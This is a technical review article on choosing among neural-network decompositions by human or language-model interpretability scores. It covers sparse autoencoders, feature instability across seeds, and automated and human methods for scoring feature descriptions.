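# Human interpretability scores as a criterion for choosing among decompositions of a neural network

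## Why is a criterion needed for choosing among decompositions?

An interpretability score measures how well people, or language models standing in for people, can describe or recognise one part of a neural network's internal activity. Such scores come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers in the field usually begin by breaking a network's activity into parts, but many different decompositions fit the same activity about equally well. Researchers commonly choose the decomposition whose parts have clear descriptions. Whether that is a good criterion depends partly on why so many decompositions fit.

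### Activations, features and superposition

Every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, a position is roughly a word or piece of a word. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) decomposes activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, mainly at a site where each activation has 512 numbers. Most work on decomposition treats a list of 512 numbers as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

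Individual neurons are often poor units for decomposing a network, although they look like the natural choice because in many layers each number is the output of one neuron. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that is active for only one concept monosemantic.

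The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always active, the networks kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This caused interference, since one active feature then looks like several others being slightly active, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

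In this picture, an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. A feature is a candidate for one of those directions, together with its strength on each input, and a decomposition is a whole set of features with a rule for when each is active. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" more precisely. They considered three working definitions and thought it best not to commit to one too early. As a result, a "correct" decomposition is not fully defined even before anyone has trained anything.

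### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is real, the features are hidden in the activations and researchers have to find them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on many activations from the model under study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

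An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, setting negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt activation x̂. With f₁ to fₘ for the strengths, training in the original version minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the copy, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Newer versions replace the penalty with a hard rule. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the others to zero.

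The loss needs both the reconstruction term and the sparsity penalty. Any set of directions that spans the space can reconstruct every activation exactly if the strengths can take either sign, so reconstruction alone can't determine which set to choose. The penalty rules out most of these sets by increasing the loss when directions are active. Cunningham and colleagues treated each activation as a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" features, and hoped that each feature would have a close counterpart in the learned dictionary. This hope is reasonable if the loss has one best solution and that solution is the true set of features. A very small example shows that the best solution can differ from the true set.

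### Two dictionaries for coloured shapes

Suppose a network sees four inputs: a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a red circle. It represents each by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. The four directions (blue, red, square, circle) have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The activation for a blue square is therefore blue + square, which has length √2.

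One dictionary contains the four attributes, and another contains their four combinations, each a unit vector halfway between a colour direction and a shape direction.

| | Attribute dictionary | Combination dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | blue; red; square; circle | blue square; blue circle; red square; red circle |
| Code for a blue square | 1 × blue + 1 × square | 1.41 × blue square |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
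| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |

The figures are the same for the other three inputs. Both dictionaries have four features and rebuild every input exactly, so we can't choose between them by fit or size. An ordinary encoder can compute either code. For example, the feature for "blue square" only needs a threshold high enough that it activates when both attributes match but not when just one does.

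The penalty favours the wrong decomposition. It is 2λ for the attributes and 1.41λ for the combinations, so the combinations have the lower loss, even though the network in the example builds its activations from attributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with three colours and three shapes, where the attributes need six features and the combinations need nine. A small SAE might then learn the six attributes, while a larger one has room for the nine combinations, which have a lower penalty.

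An interpretability score can't help choose among these decompositions, because all eight features would get the highest score. For example, "active on blue shapes" describes one feature perfectly, and "active on blue squares" describes another just as well.

Sometimes the right units are combinations of attributes, so the loss is not always at fault. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses a similar example of coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, and includes a network whose real units are combinations, with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still pick out "red" in that network, even though, in Olah's view, the network has no red feature. A good description or successful detection therefore doesn't show whether a network's units are attributes or combinations.

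The two dictionaries can differ in how accurately they reconstruct activations from new inputs. If the network represented a square with no colour, the attribute dictionary would rebuild the activation exactly, but the dictionary of four combinations could not. This difference can be observed only if such inputs occur. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, states that if two true features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the example had no blue circles or red squares, blue and square would always occur together, and the remaining activations could not be used to tell them apart.

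Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have more than one interpretation. If the network sees two objects at once and adds up their directions, a blue square with a red circle produces the same activation as a blue circle with a red square. The combination dictionary can encode this activation as either pair, with two active features and a total strength of about 2.83 in both cases, but the two codes translate into different English sentences.

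### Trained networks have the same problem

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check a decomposition against them. They can check whether a method gives the same answer twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. They then looked for the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets of features, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

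The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by that rule. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. They attributed this to the loss having many local optima where training can converge.

The unshared features are often interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.72 for these SAEs, yet the most similar feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features scored higher on average, but someone who had trained only one SAE would have no reason to suspect that this feature depended on the random seed.

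In more recent work, the disagreement between seeds looks less drastic. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature had a similar counterpart in another run. The average was about 75%. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the model and dictionary size differ and the matching rule uses only decoder directions. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

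Unstable features rarely recur individually, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space from run to run. Similarly, two people could draw different pairs of axes on the same flat sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 80 known features pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team does not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. But if many do, the stability of the region is of limited help to anyone who wants to describe features one by one, because those descriptions apply to individual directions, which vary between seeds.

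Changing how SAEs are trained can reduce the instability, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same study, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%, with about 62 features active per input), but they captured only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active features. More training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share then levelled off at around 8%.

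SAEs also need far less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million activations. But only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million, and only 29% did at 50 million. The paper also proves that the two dictionaries converge as data grows, but the proof assumes the very point in dispute, that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features up to their order.

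Dictionary size is also a free choice. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell steadily with size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so it gave no reason to stop at any particular size. The team then inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the error changed. Some features raised the error because they duplicated what was already there, while others lowered it by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

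Small dictionaries are incomplete. Large ones have the opposite fault, because their features can be combinations of simpler ones, as in the blue square example. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. On average, about four parts were enough for each feature. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts do not. But the whole feature and its parts are all interpretable, and it is hard to see how we could use descriptions to decide which of them is the unit.

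The same problem arises outside SAEs, even with stricter kinds of explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for it in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

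They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for groups of neurons whose states respond to interventions just as the algorithm's do. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto neurons that matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in the series had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, though not to one.

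These are toy networks, and a large language model might be more constrained. Méloux and colleagues reply that this needs to be shown, and they offer one piece of evidence against it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The study bears on SAEs indirectly, since it concerns whole computations rather than the parts of a single activation. It mainly shows that many different explanations can pass causal tests, even though these tests are much more demanding than reconstruction error.

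### The pluralist's difficulty

These differences need not be a problem for someone who treats a decomposition as a useful summary. Paulo and Belrose take roughly this view, and suggest treating an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful way to divide activation space. Summaries can differ without contradicting each other, especially when one is coarser. Méloux and colleagues therefore reserve "incompatible" for explanations that share a goal and a method of simplifying but describe different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. SAEs of different sizes might not count as incompatible, because they simplify to different degrees. That argument does not apply to two SAEs that differ only in their seed, if researchers present each as the list of units the network computes with.

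The conflict between the two coloured-shape dictionaries matters in practice because they allow different properties to be changed separately, even though they reproduce the same activations. Suppose someone wants to remove "blue" from the network's representation of a blue square. With the attribute dictionary, they can switch off one feature and keep the square. With the combination dictionary, the only active feature is "blue square", so switching it off removes the shape too.

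A pluralist about decompositions holds that several incompatible ones may be acceptable at the same time, though not that all of them are. This position has respected precedents in the philosophy of science. Consider a dictionary with a separate feature for every distinct activation in the training data. It is only a lookup table, yet it scores very well on fit and sparsity because it rebuilds each activation exactly with a single active feature. With four inputs, the combination dictionary is already such a table. A pluralist will want to exclude lookup tables, and needs a reason that does not appeal to the one true decomposition. Simplicity seems inadequate. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node.

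Legibility is an obvious candidate for the missing condition. Decomposing a network is meant to help people understand it, and a decomposition that nobody can understand fails at this however well it fits. Legibility is also easy to estimate now that language models can write descriptions of features and test them on new text. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used such autointerpretability scores to argue that SAE features were better than neurons, random directions and the output of two older statistical methods. In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues listed automated interpretability among the measures in SAEBench, which they call the standard benchmark for SAEs.

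"Using legibility as a criterion" can mean three things, which need different amounts of support. The most ambitious use is to set a minimum score that a decomposition must reach to count as an acceptable description of the network. If a network computes with quantities that have no short name in any human language, an accurate description of it will fail this test. The test may also accept too much, as the Supreme Court feature suggests, because that feature scored high but vanished when the seed changed.

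A score can also rank decompositions, so that one averaging 0.8 is preferred to one averaging 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues used scores this way. Ranking doesn't exclude any decomposition, but it is valid only if the difference between two scores reflects a difference between the decompositions, and not the choice of text samples or the biases of the scoring model. It also requires deciding how much fit to give up for interpretability, because the more interpretable decomposition may fit worse.

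The most modest use of human interpretability scores is to break ties between decompositions that do equally well on fit, causal tests and any other requirements. A bias toward familiar concepts would do less damage here, because every remaining candidate has already met those requirements. However, decompositions that tie on everything else may also be equally easy to interpret. For example, attributes such as "blue" and "square" are as easy to put into words as combinations such as "blue square", and the way to choose between them is to switch off "blue" and see whether the network still treats the input as a square.

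## How do language models score features and explanations?

Researchers need a score for each feature whether they use legibility as a threshold, a ranking or a tie-breaker. A large SAE has too many features for people to rate, so the scores usually come from language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the standard procedure. GPT-4 wrote a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then tested each description. Later researchers applied the procedure to SAE features and developed tests that need less compute, including some that need no description.

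### From passages to a score

Researchers collect passages on which a feature is active, and a language model called the explainer describes what those passages have in common. A scorer model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on passages that the explainer has not seen. The researchers compare these predictions with the feature's real activity. The same model can fill both roles, as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues.

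Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the models under study on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded when each feature was active. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer on Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. Nobody can describe a feature that never activates in the sample, so an average score covers only the features common enough to appear in the chosen text.

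For each remaining feature, the explainer (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) was given 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active in passages containing "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues expect this set-up to miss features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

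The tests differ mainly in what the evaluating model has to do.

| Score | Task | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Use the description to predict the feature's strength at every token | Correlation with the true strengths | 0 |
| Detection | Use the description to say whether a passage activates the feature | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Use the description to say whether the right tokens are highlighted | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
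| Purity | Rate how clearly a passage expresses the description | Average precision of the feature's strengths | Share of passages that match |
| Intruder detection | Find the one passage in five that does not activate the feature | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| Example embedding | Compare passages as vectors | AUC | 0.5 |
| MonoSemanticity Score | Compare activating images as vectors | Average similarity | Depends on the image encoder |

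AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. The chance level of 0.5 for accuracy assumes equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used simulation, where the score is the Pearson correlation between the strengths the scorer predicts and the true ones. With aᵢ for the true strength at token i, sᵢ for the simulated strength, and ā and s̄ for their averages,

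r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

Suppose a feature responds to the idea of returning. On the five tokens "We will return straight back", its true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. A scorer whose description mentions only the verb "return" might simulate 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The means are 2.4 and 2, the numerator of the correlation is 56, and the denominator is √(51.2 × 80) = 64. The score is therefore 0.875, even though the scorer missed one of the two active tokens. If it had simulated 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, finding only "back", the score would have been 0.25. A description therefore scores well mainly by identifying the strongest activations. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predicting 1 instead of 10 at "return" would still give 0.875.

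Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of the passages that activate the feature most and passages drawn at random. They include the top passages because activations are so rare that a small random sample might contain none. However, this mixture inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, gave the example in 2024 of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" picks out the right token in every activating passage. It is wrong about every other use of "stop", but few random passages contain the word, so the error hardly affects the score.

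High simulation scores were rare in the original work. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found errors even in the top 0.6% of descriptions by GPT-4's own assessment. It treated each description as a prediction of when the neuron is active. These predictions had a precision of 0.64, so the neuron was inactive in about a third of the cases where the description implied activity.

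### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scorer makes a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulating one token at a time with Llama 70B would cost about $18,700 for 100,000 features. Detection would cost $588, since the scorer only predicts whether a passage activates the feature. They also argued that little is lost by ignoring activation strength, because an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so whether it is active at all could account for most of its variation.

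Suppose a scorer judges ten passages, five of which activate the feature. It marks four of those five as matches, and one of the other five. Eight of its ten judgments are correct, so its accuracy is 0.8. Detection measures whether a description identifies the right kind of passage, so the scorer gets full credit for judging "We will return straight back" correctly without knowing which words activate the feature.

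Plain accuracy can overstate a scorer's ability when one group of passages is larger than the other. EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature, so a scorer that always answered "active" would have been right 71% of the time. It therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would be 50% for such a scorer.

Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the right tokens. The scorer might be given the example sentence with either "return" and "back" or "We" and "straight" highlighted, and it has to classify the highlighting as correct or incorrect. A description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. In EleutherAI's early experiments, the scorer failed badly at recognising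 incorrect highlighting, even though the wrong tokens were random and should have been easy to reject. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that don't rely on the scorer's judgment. Surprisal scoring measures how much more a description helps a language model predict activating passages than other passages. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn text into vectors, then checks whether the description's vector is closer to those of activating passages than to those of other passages. Embedding scoring was the cheapest test, at about $50 for 100,000 features.

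### Rare features

A test set in which half the passages activate the feature is very different from ordinary text. The table below applies the detection example's hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (20%) to a feature that is active in one passage in 1,000.

| | Test set | One million ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 5 | 1,000 |
| Activating passages the scorer marks | 4 | 800 |
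| Non-activating passages | 5 | 999,000 |
| Non-activating passages the scorer marks | 1 | 199,800 |
| Share of marked passages that activate the feature | 80% | 0.4% |

The scorer is equally good in both columns, but non-activating passages are so common in ordinary text that a 20% false-alarm rate produces about 250 false matches for every true one. Many SAE features activate even more rarely. According to Paulo and colleagues, activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the total for each feature. At 0.01%, only about one in 2,500 marked passages would be a true match.

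If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000 and a scorer correctly marks 80% of those passages, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the marked passages to be correct. The usual tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Paulo and colleagues compared methods using 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Even if a scorer makes no false alarms on 100 non-activating passages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 2.6% of marked passages would activate the feature.

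This matters less for comparing two equally rare features, because fewer false alarms are better for both. But a detection accuracy of 0.8 doesn't show that a description can be used to predict when a feature is active in ordinary text. Some of the false alarms may, however, come from the scorer's errors rather than from a flawed description.

Harder counterexamples would make the tests more informative. A random passage is usually about something unrelated to the feature, so rejecting it is easy. EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate features with similar directions. These passages are more likely to include near misses, such as "stop" without "don't". But the false-alarm rate on near misses would not apply to ordinary text, so researchers would still need a large random sample to estimate how often a description is right in practice.

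### Purity

In detection, the scorer tries to predict the feature's activity, which serves as the correct answer. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reverses these roles to define purity. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept (0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear), and the feature's strength serves as the prediction. *FADE* discards passages rated 1 so that unclear cases don't affect the result. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests descriptions written in a structured language, follows the same rule.

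The next step is to sort the passages from strongest to weakest activation and calculate the average precision,

AP = Σ(rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ.

Here pⱼ is the share of the j most strongly activating passages that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that are among those j. Suppose there are six passages, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and the concept appears in the first, second and fourth. The precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at those positions, so the purity is about 0.92. If the concept appeared in the third, fourth and sixth instead, the purity would be about 0.44. Purity is high when a feature activates strongly only on passages that fit its description.

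Puri and colleagues calculate three measures besides purity. Responsiveness uses the same ratings to measure how well the feature's strength separates passages with the concept from passages without it. Clarity measures whether passages that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the model being studied write more about the concept.

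Together, these measures can help distinguish a bad description from a polysemantic feature. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description fit natural passages closely enough for responsiveness and purity to be high, but it was too vague for a model to write new passages that activated the feature. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but purity was low, which Puri and colleagues took as a sign of polysemanticity. A third feature's description was too broad, and both responsiveness and purity were low.

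A description can also have a high simulation score and low purity. Puri and colleagues found many such cases among published descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B. These descriptions were written by an explainer whose training favoured high simulation scores. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Training an explainer to do well on one test evidently does not guarantee that its descriptions will do well on others.

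Despite its name, purity can be high for a feature that encodes unrelated topics. Puri and colleagues allow this as long as the description covers all the topics. For example, a feature active on recipes and court rulings would have low purity with the description "recipes", but the same feature could have high purity with "recipes or court rulings".

### Scores without descriptions

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores features without showing the evaluator a description, so the wording of a description can't affect the score. A language model sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one, and it has to pick out the intruder. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and the score is the model's average accuracy across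 all ten parts of that range.

Intruder detection gives higher scores to features whose activating passages resemble one another. The feature for recipes and court rulings would probably score worse on this test than it would with a description containing "or", because its passages share no theme that the intruder lacks. Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning we can express briefly. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell activating from non-activating examples.

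A variation on the task tests whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the feature's activation range. If a feature stood for one concept that was either present or absent, the evaluator should do no better than chance at finding the intruder. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when a very weakly activating passage appeared among the strongest ones, and it beat chance in many other combinations. Paulo and Belrose therefore rule out the idea that most of the features they tested were both monosemantic and either on or off. A description based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weak ones.

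Example embedding scoring is a cheaper alternative that needs no large language model. A small model turns passages into vectors, and each test passage gets the score

Δ = average similarity to its own group − average similarity to the other group,

where the groups are activating and non-activating passages and similarity means cosine similarity. These differences give an AUC, which was close to 0.5 for most of the range and between 0.64 and 0.70 for the strongest tenth. Paulo and Belrose think this underestimates how interpretable the features are. The embedding model represents the passage as a whole and is unlikely to understand which tokens the highlighting marks, so the test mostly rewards features that track a passage's topic.

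Researchers who train SAEs on image models use a similar measure, the MonoSemanticity Score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes the score as a weighted average of the cosine similarities between pairs of activating images, using vectors from an external encoder. A feature scores well if the encoder gives similar vectors to the images that activate it.

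The MonoSemanticity Score therefore depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between image pairs in general was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. If all images had equal weight, a random set would score about 0.52 with CLIP. MonoSemanticity Scores followed the same order across encoders, so a difference between two published scores may reflect the encoders instead of the features.

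Their own alternative compares images by the SAE features they activate. If one image activates the features for wings, beak and feathers, and another activates those for wings, feathers and sky, they share two of four distinct features, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. This score doesn't need an external encoder, but it depends on the rest of the dictionary. Adding a duplicate copy of a feature would raise that feature's score, because any two images that activated one copy would share both.

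### Separating the feature from the explanation

A feature can score low on a description-based test because it has no coherent meaning, because the explainer wrote a bad description or saw unrepresentative passages, or because the scorer misapplied a good description. The score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

A feature's score depends partly on the explainer, because changing the description can change the score even when the feature stays the same. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions. More capable explainers also produced higher average scores. Scores may stop rising once the explainer is capable enough, since Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, though the researchers had not adapted their prompts to Claude.

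A description's score depends on which model does the scoring. EleutherAI gave identical descriptions to scorers of different sizes and got different scores for both detection and fuzzing. The scores correlated across sizes, so researchers might be able to correct for the difference. The intruder task uses no description, so its results don't depend on an explainer, but they still depend on the evaluator's skill. Llama 3.1 8B was only 27% accurate on this task, barely above chance, and larger models did better on the same features.

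Scores also depend on the choice of passages. An explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a short, specific description that fits them well. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, such descriptions were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations produced descriptions that covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. If the test also uses only the strongest activations, it can't detect what a narrow description misses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that choices about passages, explainers and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did.

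Even a good explainer can miss a feature's pattern if it looks only at the input text. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple description fits the text that activates it. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, and they developed a separate score for such effects. A decomposition with many features like this would seem uninterpretable on the usual tests.

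Using the same explainer, scorer and passages for every decomposition makes their scores easier to compare, but the explainer may still describe some kinds of feature better than others. For example, it might recognise legal citations but miss an equally regular pattern that has no common name. Two decompositions with equally coherent features could therefore get different scores, and repeating the test with the same models would reproduce the difference.

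### Scores as a definition of monosemanticity

Some papers treat a high score as equivalent to monosemanticity. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used EleutherAI's method to compare a new SAE design with older ones. Their design scored higher at every level of activation strength, and they concluded that it improved the features' monosemanticity and faithfulness. But the scores only show that the scorer could better predict the features' activity from their descriptions. A polysemantic feature could score well if its description listed all its concepts, and the test does not examine what the model uses the features for. Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by replacing the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how well the model still performed. On that test their design was roughly level with an ordinary TopK SAE.

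A score can also shape the decomposition directly. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) used the MonoSemanticity Score as their main measure of interpretability. They added a new penalty to SAE training and chose its strength to raise this score as much as possible without hurting reconstruction. Higher scores on new images confirm that the tuning worked, but they can't show that the score measures interpretability. To test that, they used human class labels to calculate class purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. This measure is unrelated to the purity in *FADE*. Class purity rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in one configuration and improved in nearly all the others. This is better evidence because they had not tuned the penalty to raise class purity.

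Filus and Pokuciński note that researchers have no agreed definition of monosemanticity, so a paper can define it as a high score. But then a high score can't also be evidence that a feature is monosemantic in some further sense, for example that the network uses it as a single unit.

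## How do people rate features, and do machine scores agree with them?

Language models score features in place of people, so researchers need human judgments to check those scores against. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and consider a language model's scores valid only if they correlate strongly with human ones. But researchers collect human judgments in several ways, and a model that does well on one task may do worse on another.

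### Word intrusion

Researchers used human judgment to compare models long before SAEs. An early case involved topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. A topic assigns probabilities to words, so one about painting might give high probability to "artist", "gallery" and "museum". Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents outside its training set.

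*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics found by a topic model. In its word intrusion task, people saw a topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Nearly everyone finds the intruder if it is "apple" and the other words are all animals, but if the topic has no theme, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. A topic's score was the share of people who found the intruder. Paulo and Belrose adapted this task for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by replacing the words with passages.

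Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, and had eight online workers do each task. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics got the worst human scores. Across all the models, those with better likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion. Choosing a model may therefore mean giving up some fit for legibility, or the reverse.

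Chang and colleagues pointed out that part of this result may come from the task. The intruder is a typical word from another topic, which may be closely related if the model has correlated topics. The intruder would then be hard to spot even if the topic being tested were perfectly coherent.

Low scores can also be hard to interpret. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of participants picked "taxis" as the intruder even though it was one of the topic's own words. Perhaps the model had made a mistake, but taxis and legislation may well appear in the same articles in a collection of New York news. The score shows that people and the model disagreed, but not which of them had the better account of the collection.

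### Rubrics and forced choice

In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one team member used a rubric to rate SAE features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the feature's activity and its effect on the model's output. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it comes from one person's ratings, and the rubric gives credit for confidence, which can be misplaced.

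A forced-choice task has a right answer, so it doesn't depend on how confident people feel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to study units in GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. For each unit, participants saw reference images that activated it strongly and others that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. With no reference images, they were close to chance (50%). People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

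Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how helpful the reference images were, so they made the task as easy as they could. They chose one new image that activated the unit very strongly and another that activated it hardly at all or negatively.

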